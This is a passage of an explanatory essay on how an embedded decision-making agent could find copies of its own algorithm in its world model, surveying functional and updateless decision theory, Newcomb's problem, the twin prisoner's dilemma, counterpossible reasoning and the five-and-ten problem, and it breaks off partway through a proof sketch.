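# How an agent could find copies of its own algorithm in its model of the world, and why it needs a definition of simulation

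## What does it mean for an agent to have copies of its algorithm in the world?

In decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, a copy of an agent is another part of the world that runs the agent's decision algorithm. Two robots with the same software are copies of each other. A machine that predicts what a person will do by going through that person's reasoning step by step may also contain a copy of that person. Copies matter because, on some theories of rational choice, an agent should choose as though it were deciding the output of its algorithm everywhere the algorithm runs. To follow such a theory, the agent must know where its algorithm runs, so it needs a criterion for when one system simulates another. Finding that criterion is as much a problem in the philosophy of computation as in decision theory.

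### Program, function and run

A decision algorithm is a program that takes what an agent knows and observes as input and gives an act as output. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the online post from which updateless decision theory grew, Wei Dai (2009) reduces an agent to its source code S, an input X that holds all its memories and sensory data, and an output Y. Deciding means picking Y. Dai adds that "run S" doesn't explain how to pick Y, because the question is what S should be.

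People use the word "program" loosely for a text, a function or a run, which causes confusion here. A program's text is a string of characters. The function it computes is a mathematical object that pairs every input with an output and has no place or date. A run is a physical process in a particular chip or brain at a particular time. In *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, Yanofsky (2010) gives the example of students who program mergesort. They will hand in different texts, and other students might program quicksort, which sorts by another method, but all their programs compute the same function. Yanofsky places the algorithm between text and function, defining it as a set of programs that are "essentially" the same, for instance because they differ only in the order of two unrelated steps. He concedes that where to draw this line is subjective. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008),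 in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that there is no suitable way of grouping programs into such sets. There are also layers below the text. *The Philosophy of Computer Science* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how a compiler translates source code into machine code, which a processor executes, with each level leaving many options open for the level beneath it.

An agent that looks for "the same algorithm" could be looking for several things. Requiring identical text is very strict, since a trivial rewrite would hide a copy. Requiring only identical function is looser, but no general procedure can decide whether two programs compute the same function. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) nevertheless bases its theory on the function. It gives the example of two calculators of different design, on opposite sides of the globe, that both add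 6288 and 1048. Someone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other will too, although no signal passes between them. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence, because the behaviour of both devices depends on the same mathematical function. Sharing a colour by coincidence does not create this dependence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would have left the one in Tokyo pink.

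### Turing machines

To compare a program with a physical system, it helps to have a definition of "program" that leaves out keyboards and programming languages. The usual choice is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. In the account of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, such a machine has a finite set of internal states, an endless tape divided into squares that carry one symbol each, and a head that scans one square at a time. A transition rule takes the current state and the scanned symbol and specifies which symbol to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. This rule is the machine's program. Here is the rule for a machine that writes alternating 0s and 1s:

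| Current state | Scanned symbol | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | right | B |
| A | 1 | 0 | right | B |
| B | 0 | 1 | right | A |
| B | 1 | 1 | right | A |

The machine starts in state A on a tape full of 0s. It writes 0, moves right, writes 1, moves right, and repeats these steps forever. A snapshot is the machine's complete configuration: the tape's contents, the head's position and the current state. A run is a sequence of snapshots.

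This machine's head always moves to a new square, so it never scans a 1, and the machine never uses two of the four lines in its table. Changing those two lines would not change the run. A full record of what a system did is therefore not enough to tell which program it was running, because that also depends on what the system would have done in situations that never arose.

The symbols also need an interpretation. The encyclopedia describes an adding machine that represents a number *n* by a row of *n* + 1 ones. To add 3 and 4, it starts with four ones, a 0 and five ones. It erases a one, fills the gap and erases another one, which leaves eight ones, representing 7. Its transition rule doesn't refer to numbers, so the machine adds only under a convention that people bring to it.

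Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, according to which every computable function has a Turing machine that computes it. So if an agent's decision algorithm is any kind of program, some Turing machine computes the same function. The thesis does not imply that this machine computes the function in the same way as the original program.

### Agents inside the world they model

A world model is an agent's internal description of its surroundings. Yudkowsky and Soares leave its form open. It might be a collection of beliefs and intuitions, a full probability distribution, or an approximation stored in a neural network. For each available act, the agent alters a version of the model to show how things might look if it took that act. It then compares these versions to choose. Dai more specifically treats the universe as a program that runs the agent's algorithm, S, as a subroutine,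 so the history of the world is a run of that program.

Such a model has to include the agent, but much of traditional decision theory leaves the agent out. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difference with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, so he treats it as a function from button presses to pixels and looks for the presses that lead to the best result. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy has no controller, because she is part of the environment she is trying to improve. She is made of the same material as the rest of it and is smaller than it, and her future decisions are facts about it. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like her embedded.

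Emmy's world is large enough to contain a copy of her, whereas Alexei's game is smaller than he is and has no room for a copy of him. Demski and Garrabrant describe two robots that have had the same experiences and run the same source code. They leave open whether the first robot should act as if her decisions controlled both, since the answer depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself". Either way, Emmy cannot assume that her decision enters the world at a single point, as Alexei's does at the controller.

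Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) give this picture a mathematical form in *The World Is Bigger!*, a machine learning paper. Their agent is an automaton that occupies a finite region of an environment. The environment can carry out any computation, follows the same local rule everywhere, and has greater capacity than any agent within it. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own present colour and those of its eight neighbours. Life can simulate a universal Turing machine, which runs any program it is given, so for any decision algorithm, some arrangement of cells could run it. Because the rule is the same everywhere, a copy of that arrangement in the same surroundings would run the same algorithm anywhere else on the grid.

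A world with room for copies of an agent's algorithm need not contain any. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways that similar agents come about. They may have a common origin, as when several AI systems are instances of one base model or when organisms share genes, or they may independently develop analogous strategies for a similar task. Neither guarantees an exact copy, though instances of one model come close.

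An embedded agent is too small to model the world in every detail, since it would have to model itself in every detail too. *Embedded World-Models*, a chapter of Demski and Garrabrant's work on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, says that an agent cannot fit inside its own head. The chapter also allows for an agent that knows the true laws and starting conditions of its universe but can infer their consequences only very roughly. Such an agent would have a correct world program, and copies of its algorithm could be running in that program without the agent having noticed.

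### The twin and the predictor

Two thought experiments dominate the discussion. One is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players in separate rooms, unable to communicate, must each cooperate or defect. Both do well if both cooperate and badly if both defect, but each does slightly better by defecting, whatever the other does. In the twin version, the players are exact duplicates. Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that both reason in the same way from the same considerations, and that both know this. Meulemans and colleagues use two identical copies of an AI agent.

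The other case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick made known in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). A player has enormous confidence in a being's power to predict people's choices. The player faces a transparent box with a modest sum in it and an opaque box that contains either a fortune or nothing, and may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before the player chooses, the being puts the fortune in the opaque box if and only if it predicts that the player will take only that box.

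A predictor can work by simulating the player. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, David Lewis (1979) treated simulation as the prime example of a predictive process, in which the predictor makes a replica of the player, puts it in a replica of the situation, and sees what it does. Such a predictor runs the player's algorithm before the player does, so the contents of the opaque box in Newcomb's problem depend on what the copy decided. Lewis used this connection to argue that the Prisoners' Dilemma and Newcomb's problem have the same structure. A good predictor doesn't have to contain a copy of the player, though, and could instead work from notes or a rough psychological theory.

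Four theories of choice recur in the debate over these cases:

- Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best.
- Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it chooses the act that would be the best news about the world.
- Under functional decision theory (FDT), the theory of Yudkowsky and Soares, it chooses the output of its decision algorithm that would be best if every system that depends on the algorithm changed too. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) has a slogan for this: choose how you would like all instances of your decision function to behave.
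- Under updateless decision theory (UDT), it chooses the output whose logical consequences are best across all the world programs it cares about. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in the wiki of an online forum, describes the object of choice as a whole mapping from observations to actions, which the agent evaluates by its prior beliefs.

The word "instances" in the slogan for FDT takes for granted that someone can say what counts as one.

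### How a program can know its own text

To look for its algorithm, an agent must first have a description of it. This seems to lead to a regress, because a program that contained its own full text would have to contain, within that text, the text again. Programmers get around this with a technique called quining, in which one piece of text does duty both as an instruction and as the material for the instruction. An English sentence can do the same:

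> Write out the next phrase, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write out the next phrase, then write it again in quotation marks:"

Whoever follows the instruction writes out the whole sentence, including the part in quotation marks. A program that works this way can keep its own text in memory instead of printing it, and then treat that text as it would any other program's. Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, from 1938, shows that this method is general. Demski and Garrabrant use quining to write toy worlds of a few lines in which the agent's code and the universe's code refer to each other. Yudkowsky and Soares need it because an FDT agent's world model has to contain a variable for the output of FDT when run on that same model. They consider this self-reference harmless because the agent can have such a variable without knowing its value.

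That value is harder to obtain. An agent that ran its own program to see what it will choose would never finish, because each run would start another. MIRI describes the same loop for two agents that each try to run the other. Quining also does not remove the limit that size places on self-knowledge, because even if a program's text is short, a complete description of the physical state of the machine running it, including its memory, is not.

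### The search

Suppose an agent has a model of the world and a program P that represents the agent. Because the agent is part of the world, it expects to find P running at least once in the model, and it wants to know what else in the model runs P. If several programs represent the agent equally well, it can consider them one at a time.

In the easiest case, the model is a world program that calls P by name, and a text search finds every call. Dai considers a harder case, in which the world program calls a differently written subroutine that always gives the same output as S. A model at the level of particles, or of cells on a grid, is harder still. It contains the robot in the next room only as a region of matter, with no labels for its input, states or output. There is no text to compare with P, and nobody can compare functions before deciding which bits of matter are the input and which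 are the output.

Yudkowsky and Soares set the difficulty aside by giving their agent a correct graph of what depends on its algorithm. They call the task of deducing such dependencies from observation and experiment "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of their theory. An agent without that graph needs a test for whether any given part of its world model simulates P.

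## Why would an agent look for copies, and what would it do with them?

How strict a test for copies has to be depends on what the agent wants them for. *Monk Treehouse* (2018), a post on an online forum for AI alignment research, names two uses. An agent may suppose that every copy gives some other output and trace what would follow. Or it may merely assume that each copy's output will equal its own. The first use requires places in the world model where the agent can make a change, while the second requires only a reliable equality. (The title refers to an imaginary computer in a treehouse, which may collapse if anyone moves one of its parts.)

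### Changing a copy's output, or only matching it

Suppose a robot must press a green or a red button while a copy of it faces the same choice in the next room. To use the copy in the first way, the robot finds the copy's output in its model, changes it from "green" to "red", and works out what pressing red would cause. The definition of simulation must therefore identify which part of the model is the copy's output and specify what counts as changing it. The rest of the model must still make sense after the change. In a model made of particles, countless arrangements would amount to the copy pressing red, and the robot would need a way to choose among them.

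Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, find this difficulty even with an agent's own act. An accurate model would show the act arising from many transistors or neurons, so someone has to choose which part of the model to treat as a single item. That choice can leave out facts that matter to the agent's decision. Their example is an agent that might overheat and that needs more computation for some acts than for others.

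For the second use, the robot only adds an equation to its model that sets the copy's button press equal to its own. It has to know which part of the model is the copy's output, but not how to alter the copy's insides. However, the equation must hold for both buttons, including the one the robot doesn't press. Suppose an agent has played many rounds against a machine that always prints "cooperate", and has cooperated every time. Their outputs will match for as long as the agent cooperates, but if it defected, the machine would still cooperate. An agent that assumed the outputs must always match would keep cooperating and never find out that the equation was wrong. So even the second use needs a definition that covers situations that never arise.

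### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, the two uses lead to the same comparison. A common choice of payoffs gives the agent these amounts:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

An agent that follows CDT assigns some probability *p* to the opponent's cooperating and holds it constant while comparing its own acts. The expected payoff is 3*p* for cooperating and 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, for defecting. Defecting is therefore better by 1 + *p*, whatever *p* is. But if the opponent is a copy, the payoffs of 5 and 0 are impossible, because they require the two players to act differently. An agent that knows this compares 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates.

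Usually an agent won't be certain. Let *r* be its credence that the opponent is a copy, and let *c* be the chance that an opponent who is not a copy cooperates, regardless of what the agent does. The expected payoffs are:

- Cooperating: 3*r* + 3*c*(1 − *r*)
- Defecting: *r* + (1 + 4*c*)(1 − *r*)

Subtracting the second from the first shows that cooperation is better when

2*r* > (1 − *r*)(1 + *c*).

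If other opponents always defect (*c* = 0), *r* must exceed 1/3. If they always cooperate (*c* = 1), *r* must exceed 1/2, because defecting against them gains more.

Each side of the inequality is the loss from one kind of mistake, weighted by its probability. The 2 on the left is the agent's loss when it misses a real copy. It defects, its copy makes the same mistake, and both get 1 instead of 3. The 1 + *c* on the right is the agent's expected loss when it mistakes its opponent for a copy and cooperates. It gets 0 instead of 1 if the opponent defects, and 3 instead of 5 if the opponent cooperates.

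These thresholds depend heavily on the payoffs. Soares and Fallenstein use 3, 2, 1 and 0, which puts the threshold at 1/2 for every value of *c*. Yudkowsky and Soares give each player $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Those payoffs lower the threshold to one in a thousand.

An opponent's choice can also be correlated with the agent's when the opponent isn't a copy. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent that does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating with this opponent earns 2.4 on average and defecting earns 1.8. An agent that looked only for exact copies would miss this opponent and defect.

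### Newcomb's problem

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1,000, the opaque box holds $1,000,000 or nothing, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. Suppose the predictor uses an accurate model of the agent, so that the forecast follows the output of the agent's algorithm. If that output is "take one box", the opaque box is full with probability 0.99, and the agent expects $990,000. If it is "take both", the box is full with probability 0.01, and the agent expects 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

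An agent that overlooked the copy inside the predictor would treat the contents of the box as fixed and take both boxes. Its expected winnings would be $979,000 lower than if it had taken one box. If the agent instead saw a copy where there was none, and the contents didn't depend on its algorithm, it would lose only $1,000 by taking one box. Weighing the two mistakes as before, the agent should take one box if its credence in a real copy is above 1/980.

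A false copy can be hard to tell from a real one, because the difference lies in how a predictor makes its forecasts, which its past success doesn't reveal. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) imagine that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. The predictor has an excellent record on blue-eyed people, but nothing in it depends on how a blue-eyed agent reasons, so Levinstein and Soares say she should take both boxes.

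Mistaking something for a copy costs the agent little in Newcomb's problem, but XOR Blackmail shows how other people could exploit this kind of mistake. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who knows the truth, and who is known to be honest, writes to her asking for $1,000. He explains that he sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. Once she has the letter, paying would show that the house has no termites, so EDT recommends paying. FDT recommends refusing. Her algorithm affects whether the letter arrives, because the predictor forecasts her response, but it doesn't affect whether she has termites, so refusing saves her $1,000 in either case. If her model wrongly treated the termites as depending on her algorithm's output, FDT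 would also recommend paying, and anyone who knew this could collect $1,000 with a well-timed letter.

### The procedure of functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares state FDT as a calculation on a graph, in which each node stands for a variable and each arrow shows that one variable affects another. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with a probability distribution *P* over the variables and a graph *G* of their connections. Some variables stand for physical facts, such as the contents of a box. Others stand for the outputs of mathematical functions, such as the value of 6288 + 1048.
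2. It finds the node for the output of its own decision function, given its present inputs.
3. It follows the arrows from this node. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow leads to the agent's act and another to the prediction. The prediction leads to the contents of the opaque box, and the act and the contents together lead to the payoff.
4. It sets the node to one of the available acts, recalculates everything the arrows lead to, and leaves the rest of the model as it was.
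5. It works out the expected payoff, repeats step 4 for each other act, and outputs the act with the highest result.

In symbols, the agent outputs the act *a* that maximises E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)), where *V* is the payoff and *x* is what the agent has observed. The "do" stands for the operation in step 4, which FDT borrows from computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs. CDT uses the same operation but applies it to the node for the physical act, a difference Levinstein and Soares summarise as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." No arrow leads from the node for the act to the prediction, so under CDT the box is equally likely to be full whichever act the agent supposes, and taking both boxes always looks $1,000 better.

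This procedure combines the two uses of a copy. The agent changes only the node for its decision function, and the arrows carry the new output to every copy. But each arrow has to end at something in the model that represents a copy's output. According to *Decisions with Non-Logical Counterfactuals*, a discussion on LessWrong, an FDT agent must generally identify where in the world its decision function is computed.

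The input matters as well as the function. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second box if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. An agent using CDT or EDT that sees $1,000,000 in the second box takes both. An FDT agent uses what it sees to choose which node to change, in this case the one for its output on the input "full". The predictor's model of the agent ran on that same input. If the agent would take both boxes on seeing the second one empty, its expected payoff is $990,010 supposing the output is "take one box" and $11,000 supposing it is "take both". So it leaves the $1,000 even though it can see the million, which many philosophers think is absurd.

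### What the arrows stand for

The arrows from the decision function represent subjunctive dependence, the relation between the two distant calculators. Yudkowsky and Soares count causal dependence as a special case of it. If a scribe writes down whatever a calculator displays, her note depends on the display both causally and subjunctively, because a different display would have led to a different note.

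Subjunctive dependence doesn't require a shared history. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine calculators on different sides of the universe, one built by humans and the other by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. The order of events doesn't matter either. Levinstein and Soares allow for a prediction made before the agent was born. Malfunctions weaken the relation but don't end it. A cosmic ray might disrupt one calculator's circuits, but its display would still be good evidence of what the other displays.

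To draw FDT's graph, an agent must also find things that depend on its algorithm without running it. In Levinstein and Soares's version of Death in Damascus, Death tells a man in Damascus that he is coming for him tomorrow. The man can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and he survives if Death goes to the other city. Death, a perfect predictor, has already decided where to go. He may have run a copy of the man's algorithm or looked up the man's whereabouts in an appointment book. If the book is reliable, its entry depends on the algorithm even though the book computes nothing. When an FDT agent sets its decision node to "flee" in its model, Death goes to Aleppo too and the agent loses $1, so it chooses to stay. A search for simulations alone would miss the book, and the agent might pay for a useless journey.

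### Supposing the impossible

In step 4, the agent supposes each act in turn, but all but one of these suppositions are mathematically false. A deterministic decision function has exactly one output for a given input, just as 6288 + 1048 has exactly one sum. If the function outputs "cooperate" on the agent's present input, it outputs "defect" on that input in no possible world. Philosophers call a statement about what would follow from an impossibility a counterpossible. The agent can consider every act because it doesn't know which suppositions are impossible until it finishes deliberating, but this ignorance doesn't explain what would follow from each one.

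Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians comfortably reason about what would be true if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. An FDT agent only has to answer narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if the agent's algorithm had a different output.

They also argue that CDT is no better off, because it requires imagining that the act changes while the decision function stays the same. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) denies that CDT requires this. He replies that when people consider what would happen if someone took one box, they consider a case in which that person's decision function outputs "one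 box". That case is possible if the person could have had a different decision function.

Schwarz has three more specific worries about impossible suppositions. The first is that everything follows from an impossibility in standard logic. To prove that there is no largest prime, mathematicians suppose that there is one, accept whatever follows, and derive a contradiction. If an agent reasoned this way about its decision function having a different output, it would conclude that the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars and a round square, so it couldn't use such reasoning to compare acts.

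FDT's graph offers a reply to this. In step 4, the agent recalculates only what the arrows lead to, not everything that follows logically from its supposition, and no arrow leads to a round square. This prevents the explosion of consequences, but only because the arrows already specify which mathematical facts stay fixed and which change, and logic alone doesn't determine where the arrows should go.

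Schwarz's second worry is that an agent that supposes a false output would violate the rules of probability. It would be certain of that output while presumably remaining certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, which imply that the function does not have that output. This matters because Yudkowsky and Soares justify FDT partly by a theorem that, Schwarz says, assumes coherent probabilities.

Third, the hypothesis that an algorithm gives a certain output for a certain input isn't tied to any place or time. Philosophers have fairly good models for supposing that a particular event had gone differently, but Schwarz knows of none for general suppositions like this one. Suppose the algorithm outputs B in one problem and B′ in another. If the agent supposes that the algorithm outputs A in the first problem, may the agent still assume that it outputs B′ in the second? If not, FDT will sometimes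 recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

Kocurek (2024), in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, answers the second worry by separating the language in which an agent thinks from the language in which a theorist describes it. For example, an agent can give probability 1 to some statement being both true and not true if, while supposing this, it uses "not" in a nonstandard sense. The theorist uses "not" in the ordinary sense, in which the combination still has probability 0. The rules of probability apply to the theorist's statements, so the agent's assignment doesn't violate them. On this view, supposing an impossibility means trying out another interpretation of one's words. The agent looks for interpretations that make the supposition true and checks what else is true under them.

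Kocurek acknowledges that the account is incomplete. There are vastly many possible interpretations, and which of them are reasonable depends on the context. This gap is serious for an agent with copies. If the agent reinterprets "the output of my algorithm" to refer to defection, it must still decide whether to reinterpret "my opponent's output" in the same way, which amounts to deciding whether the opponent is a copy.

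### Supposing that one is a different kind of agent

Schwarz wonders why the supposition has to be impossible. He suggests that the agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem. This might have been true, because there are possible agents who choose A. Kocurek proposes something similar by distinguishing two readings of "my decision algorithm". The number of planets could have been seven, although the number eight could not have been seven, because "the number of planets" picks out different numbers in different possible worlds. If "my decision algorithm" likewise picks out whichever algorithm the agent would be using, its output could have been different. Kocurek thinks that FDT gives its usual advice on this reading, including in Newcomb's problem. This reading also suits human beings, who mostly don't know what their algorithm is.

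The impossibility returns if the agent is certain that it would be running the same algorithm whichever output it supposes. Kocurek calls this condition Counterfactual Robustness. He thinks that human agents rarely meet it, but that it may be reasonable for artificial agents with access to their own source code. An agent searching its world model for copies has a description of its own algorithm, so it is among those most likely to face the problem. It can still avoid the problem, because an agent can know what its program is and suppose that it had been running a different one.

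Yudkowsky and Soares considered and rejected a variant of FDT in which the agent asks what would happen if it used some other function *f* in place of its actual function *d*. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the output of *d*, so the forecast doesn't change if the agent supposes only that it uses *f* itself. To keep the forecast tied to its choice, the agent must also suppose that everyone who predicts *d* predicts as if *d* behaved like *f*. This brings back the question of what would follow if *d* had a different output.

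This reply is weak against a predictor who has examined the agent, because examining a different kind of agent would have caused the predictor to make a different forecast. It is much stronger for a twin with whom the agent shares no history, like the aliens with their calculator. If the agent supposes only that it is a different kind of agent, the alien twin stays the same, and the agent loses its reason to cooperate. A rule that such twins change together would restore that reason, but to apply the rule the agent would again need to know what counts as a twin.

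Schwarz thinks that FDT's supposition covers too much. In a case he calls Procreation, a man knows that having children would make his life miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. So if he follows FDT, he has children and ends up much worse off than a man who follows CDT. One commenter objected that the story is inconsistent if every father is certain to have made the same choice for the same reason, because a first father would have had no such reason. Schwarz answered that none of his cases involves that kind of certainty.

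The father in this story really did run the son's algorithm on the same problem, so even a perfect definition of simulation would not settle the dispute between Schwarz and the defenders of FDT. They disagree about whether an agent should take a copy into account when choosing if the copy's effects are already in place.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares admit is missing

Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. They want an operation that takes any logical or mathematical statement and updates the agent's model to show how things would be if that statement were true, but they do not know how to define one. Ordinary conditional probabilities don't work here, because nobody has defined them for logical statements that are false. They therefore give the agent a finished graph.

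CDT also relies on a graph, but Pearl has worked out how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares are unsure whether his framework can represent subjunctive dependence well enough. Levinstein and Soares add that FDT needs a measure of similarity between algorithms, because a predictor may run only a rough approximation of the agent.

Soares and Fallenstein come closest to describing the search for copies. A graph for CDT has to compress the agent's act into a single node, and a graph for a theory that tracks algorithms must also separate each algorithm from the physical processes that carry it out. They ask how the agent could recognise its own algorithm in an opponent whose program is in another language, or whose programmer has deliberately obscured it. They write that finding every copy in the world is "no easy feat".

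## Can the agent skip the search and deduce the consequences of its output?

An agent looks for copies of its algorithm to work out what would happen if the algorithm output each possible act. An agent using updateless decision theory tries to deduce those consequences directly. If it can prove that outputting "cooperate" implies a payoff of 3, it can act on that theorem without identifying which parts of the world are copies of it.

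### From calls to consequences

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai begins by treating programs as mathematical objects. Suppose the agent's code S outputs Y rather than Z on input X. Every program that calls S on X then receives Y, and the agent can trace how this changes the rest of that program's run. Dai calls these effects the computational consequences of Y. An agent that considers only these consequences still has to search the world program for calls to S, which is the easy case of the search, before it picks the output that leads to the best run of that program.

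The logical consequences of S's output cover more than a list of exact copies would, because they include effects on programs that never call S. A world program might call a differently written equivalent of S, a subroutine that returns only the first bit of S's output, or one that agrees with S on only some inputs. A list of exact copies would omit the last two, although the agent's choice affects what they do.

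In Dai's final design, the agent has a list of world programs it cares about and a utility function *U* that scores the ways they might run. For each possible output Y, it forms a probability distribution P_Y over the histories E1, E2 and so on that these programs would have if S output Y. The design doesn't mention calls, and whatever the agent knows about its copies is already in P_Y. The agent chooses the Y that maximises the sum of P_Y(E1, E2, …) × *U*(E1, E2, …) over all combinations of histories.

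This moves the difficulty to the part of the agent that supplies P_Y, which Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine." He doesn't specify how it works, or how to faithfully translate someone's preferences about a physical universe into preferences about a program.

### Counterfactual mugging

Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay the $100 on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, an agent that takes that result as given sees only a loss of $100 and refuses. A UDT agent chooses what S outputs on the input "heads" and judges that output by the whole world program, including the part that runs when the coin lands tails.

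In Dai's program the agent starts with $100. With a perfect predictor, its final balance is:

| Coin | What the world program does | If S pays | If S refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Calls S on "heads" and deducts $100 if S pays | $0 | $100 |
| Tails | Calls the predictor and adds $10,000 if it forecasts payment | $10,100 | $100 |

Paying is worth $5,050 on average and refusing $100. Now suppose the predictor is right with probability *p*, whichever output S gives. The expected balances become:

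- Paying: ½ × 0 + ½ × (100 + 10,000*p*) = 50 + 5,000*p*
- Refusing: ½ × 100 + ½ × (100 + 10,000(1 − *p*)) = 5,100 − 5,000*p*

Paying is better when *p* is above 0.505, so a predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough.

But the agent cannot determine *p* from the world program. On tails, the program calls the predictor instead of S, and Dai doesn't show the predictor's code. The agent needs to know how much its output changes the forecast. Paying costs $100 on heads and can gain $10,000 on tails, so paying is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a "will pay" forecast by more than one percentage point. If the predictor runs S, paying raises that chance from 0 to 1. If the predictor forecasts that everybody will pay, paying doesn't raise the chance at all, yet the predictor is still right about every agent that pays. To tell these two predictors apart, the agent has to look inside the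 predictor and understand how it works.

### Searching for proofs

Vladimir Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, replaced Dai's intuition subroutine with a search for proofs. His agent and his world are both short deterministic programs, and the agent can read the text of both. For Newcomb's problem, let the output 1 mean taking one box and 2 mean taking both. The world program then amounts to this:

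```
def W():
    opaque = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0
    transparent = 1000 if A() == 2 else 0
    return opaque + transparent
```

The agent, A, goes through all proofs up to some fixed length and collects theorems of the form

A() = *a* implies W() = *w*,

where *a* is an act and *w* a payoff. It finds the theorem with the largest *w* and outputs the *a* in it. Two such theorems follow easily from the text of W: that A() = 1 implies W() = 1,000,000, and that A() = 2 implies W() = 1,000. The agent doesn't need to examine its own code to prove them, and it takes one box.

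A simpler agent could replace each call to A with a constant, run the world program once for each act, and choose the act with the best result. Slepnev concedes that his method adds little to this one when the world program calls A explicitly. The two methods differ when a copy of A has different source code. In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Vladimir Nesov (2010) has the world program fill the opaque box by calling a predictor that always gives the same output as A but doesn't otherwise resemble it. An agent that replaced only the calls to A would leave the predictor's output unchanged and, like a CDT agent, take both boxes. The proof-searching agent needs the extra step of proving that the predictor's output equals A's. It then substitutes one for the other and proves the same two theorems as before.

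The twin prisoner's dilemma works in the same way. Once the agent has proved that its opponent's program gives the same output as its own, it can prove that cooperating implies a payoff of 3 and defecting implies a payoff of 1. The method also covers things that depend on the agent without running its algorithm, such as the appointment book that Death consults. If the world program makes the entry in the book follow from A's output, the agent can use that link as a step in a proof.

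Nesov thinks it is a mistake to tell an agent where its decision enters the world. In his version of Newcomb's problem, the agent's act is an explicit parameter of the world program, which draws attention to the act and away from the forecast, although both matter equally. He recommends filling in the parameter and leaving the agent to reconstruct every dependency. He says the agent is "nowhere and everywhere" at first, and that part of its work is to find out how it controls the world. Yudkowsky and Soares instead give their FDT agent a finished graph.

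Dai has remarked that UDT in this way avoids having to determine whether something in the world is an implementation of the agent. The agent makes deductions from the statement "S outputs Y", where S is a specific string of code. In principle this works even for a world program written at the level of particles. A proof about such a world might include the intermediate result that the voltage on a certain wire always matches A's output. The agent needs no rule for deciding whether this result counts as finding a copy, because it only needs the proof to be valid.

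Dai adds that human beings don't have access to their own source code, so they cannot write down S. They have sensations and memories, and he suspects they would need a theory of consciousness to get from these to a description of the objects that have them. UDT therefore doesn't let a person avoid the question of what counts as an implementation. Even if an AI system has its source code, whether it should identify itself by that code is a separate question.

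### The five-and-ten problem

All but one of the theorems that the agent compares have false premises, and in standard logic "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false. So if the agent takes one box, it is true that A() = 2 implies W() = 1,000, but also that A() = 2 implies W() = 7. The comparison stays sensible because the agent normally cannot prove statements like the second one, since it doesn't know in advance which act it will take.

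Demski and Garrabrant show how this protection can fail in the five-and-ten problem. An agent must take either $5 or $10, and it wants as much money as possible. It searches for a proof of a pair of statements, one giving the payoff for taking $5 and the other the payoff for taking $10. As soon as it has proved such a pair, it takes the act with the higher payoff in it. Now consider this pair, which seems absurd:

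"If the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if the agent takes $10, it gets $0."

The agent can prove it, by the following steps:

1. Suppose that a proof of the pair exists and that the agent finds it.
2. The agent compares $5 with $0 and takes $5.
3. The first half of the pair is then true, because an agent that takes $5 gets $5. The second half is true as well, because its premise is false.
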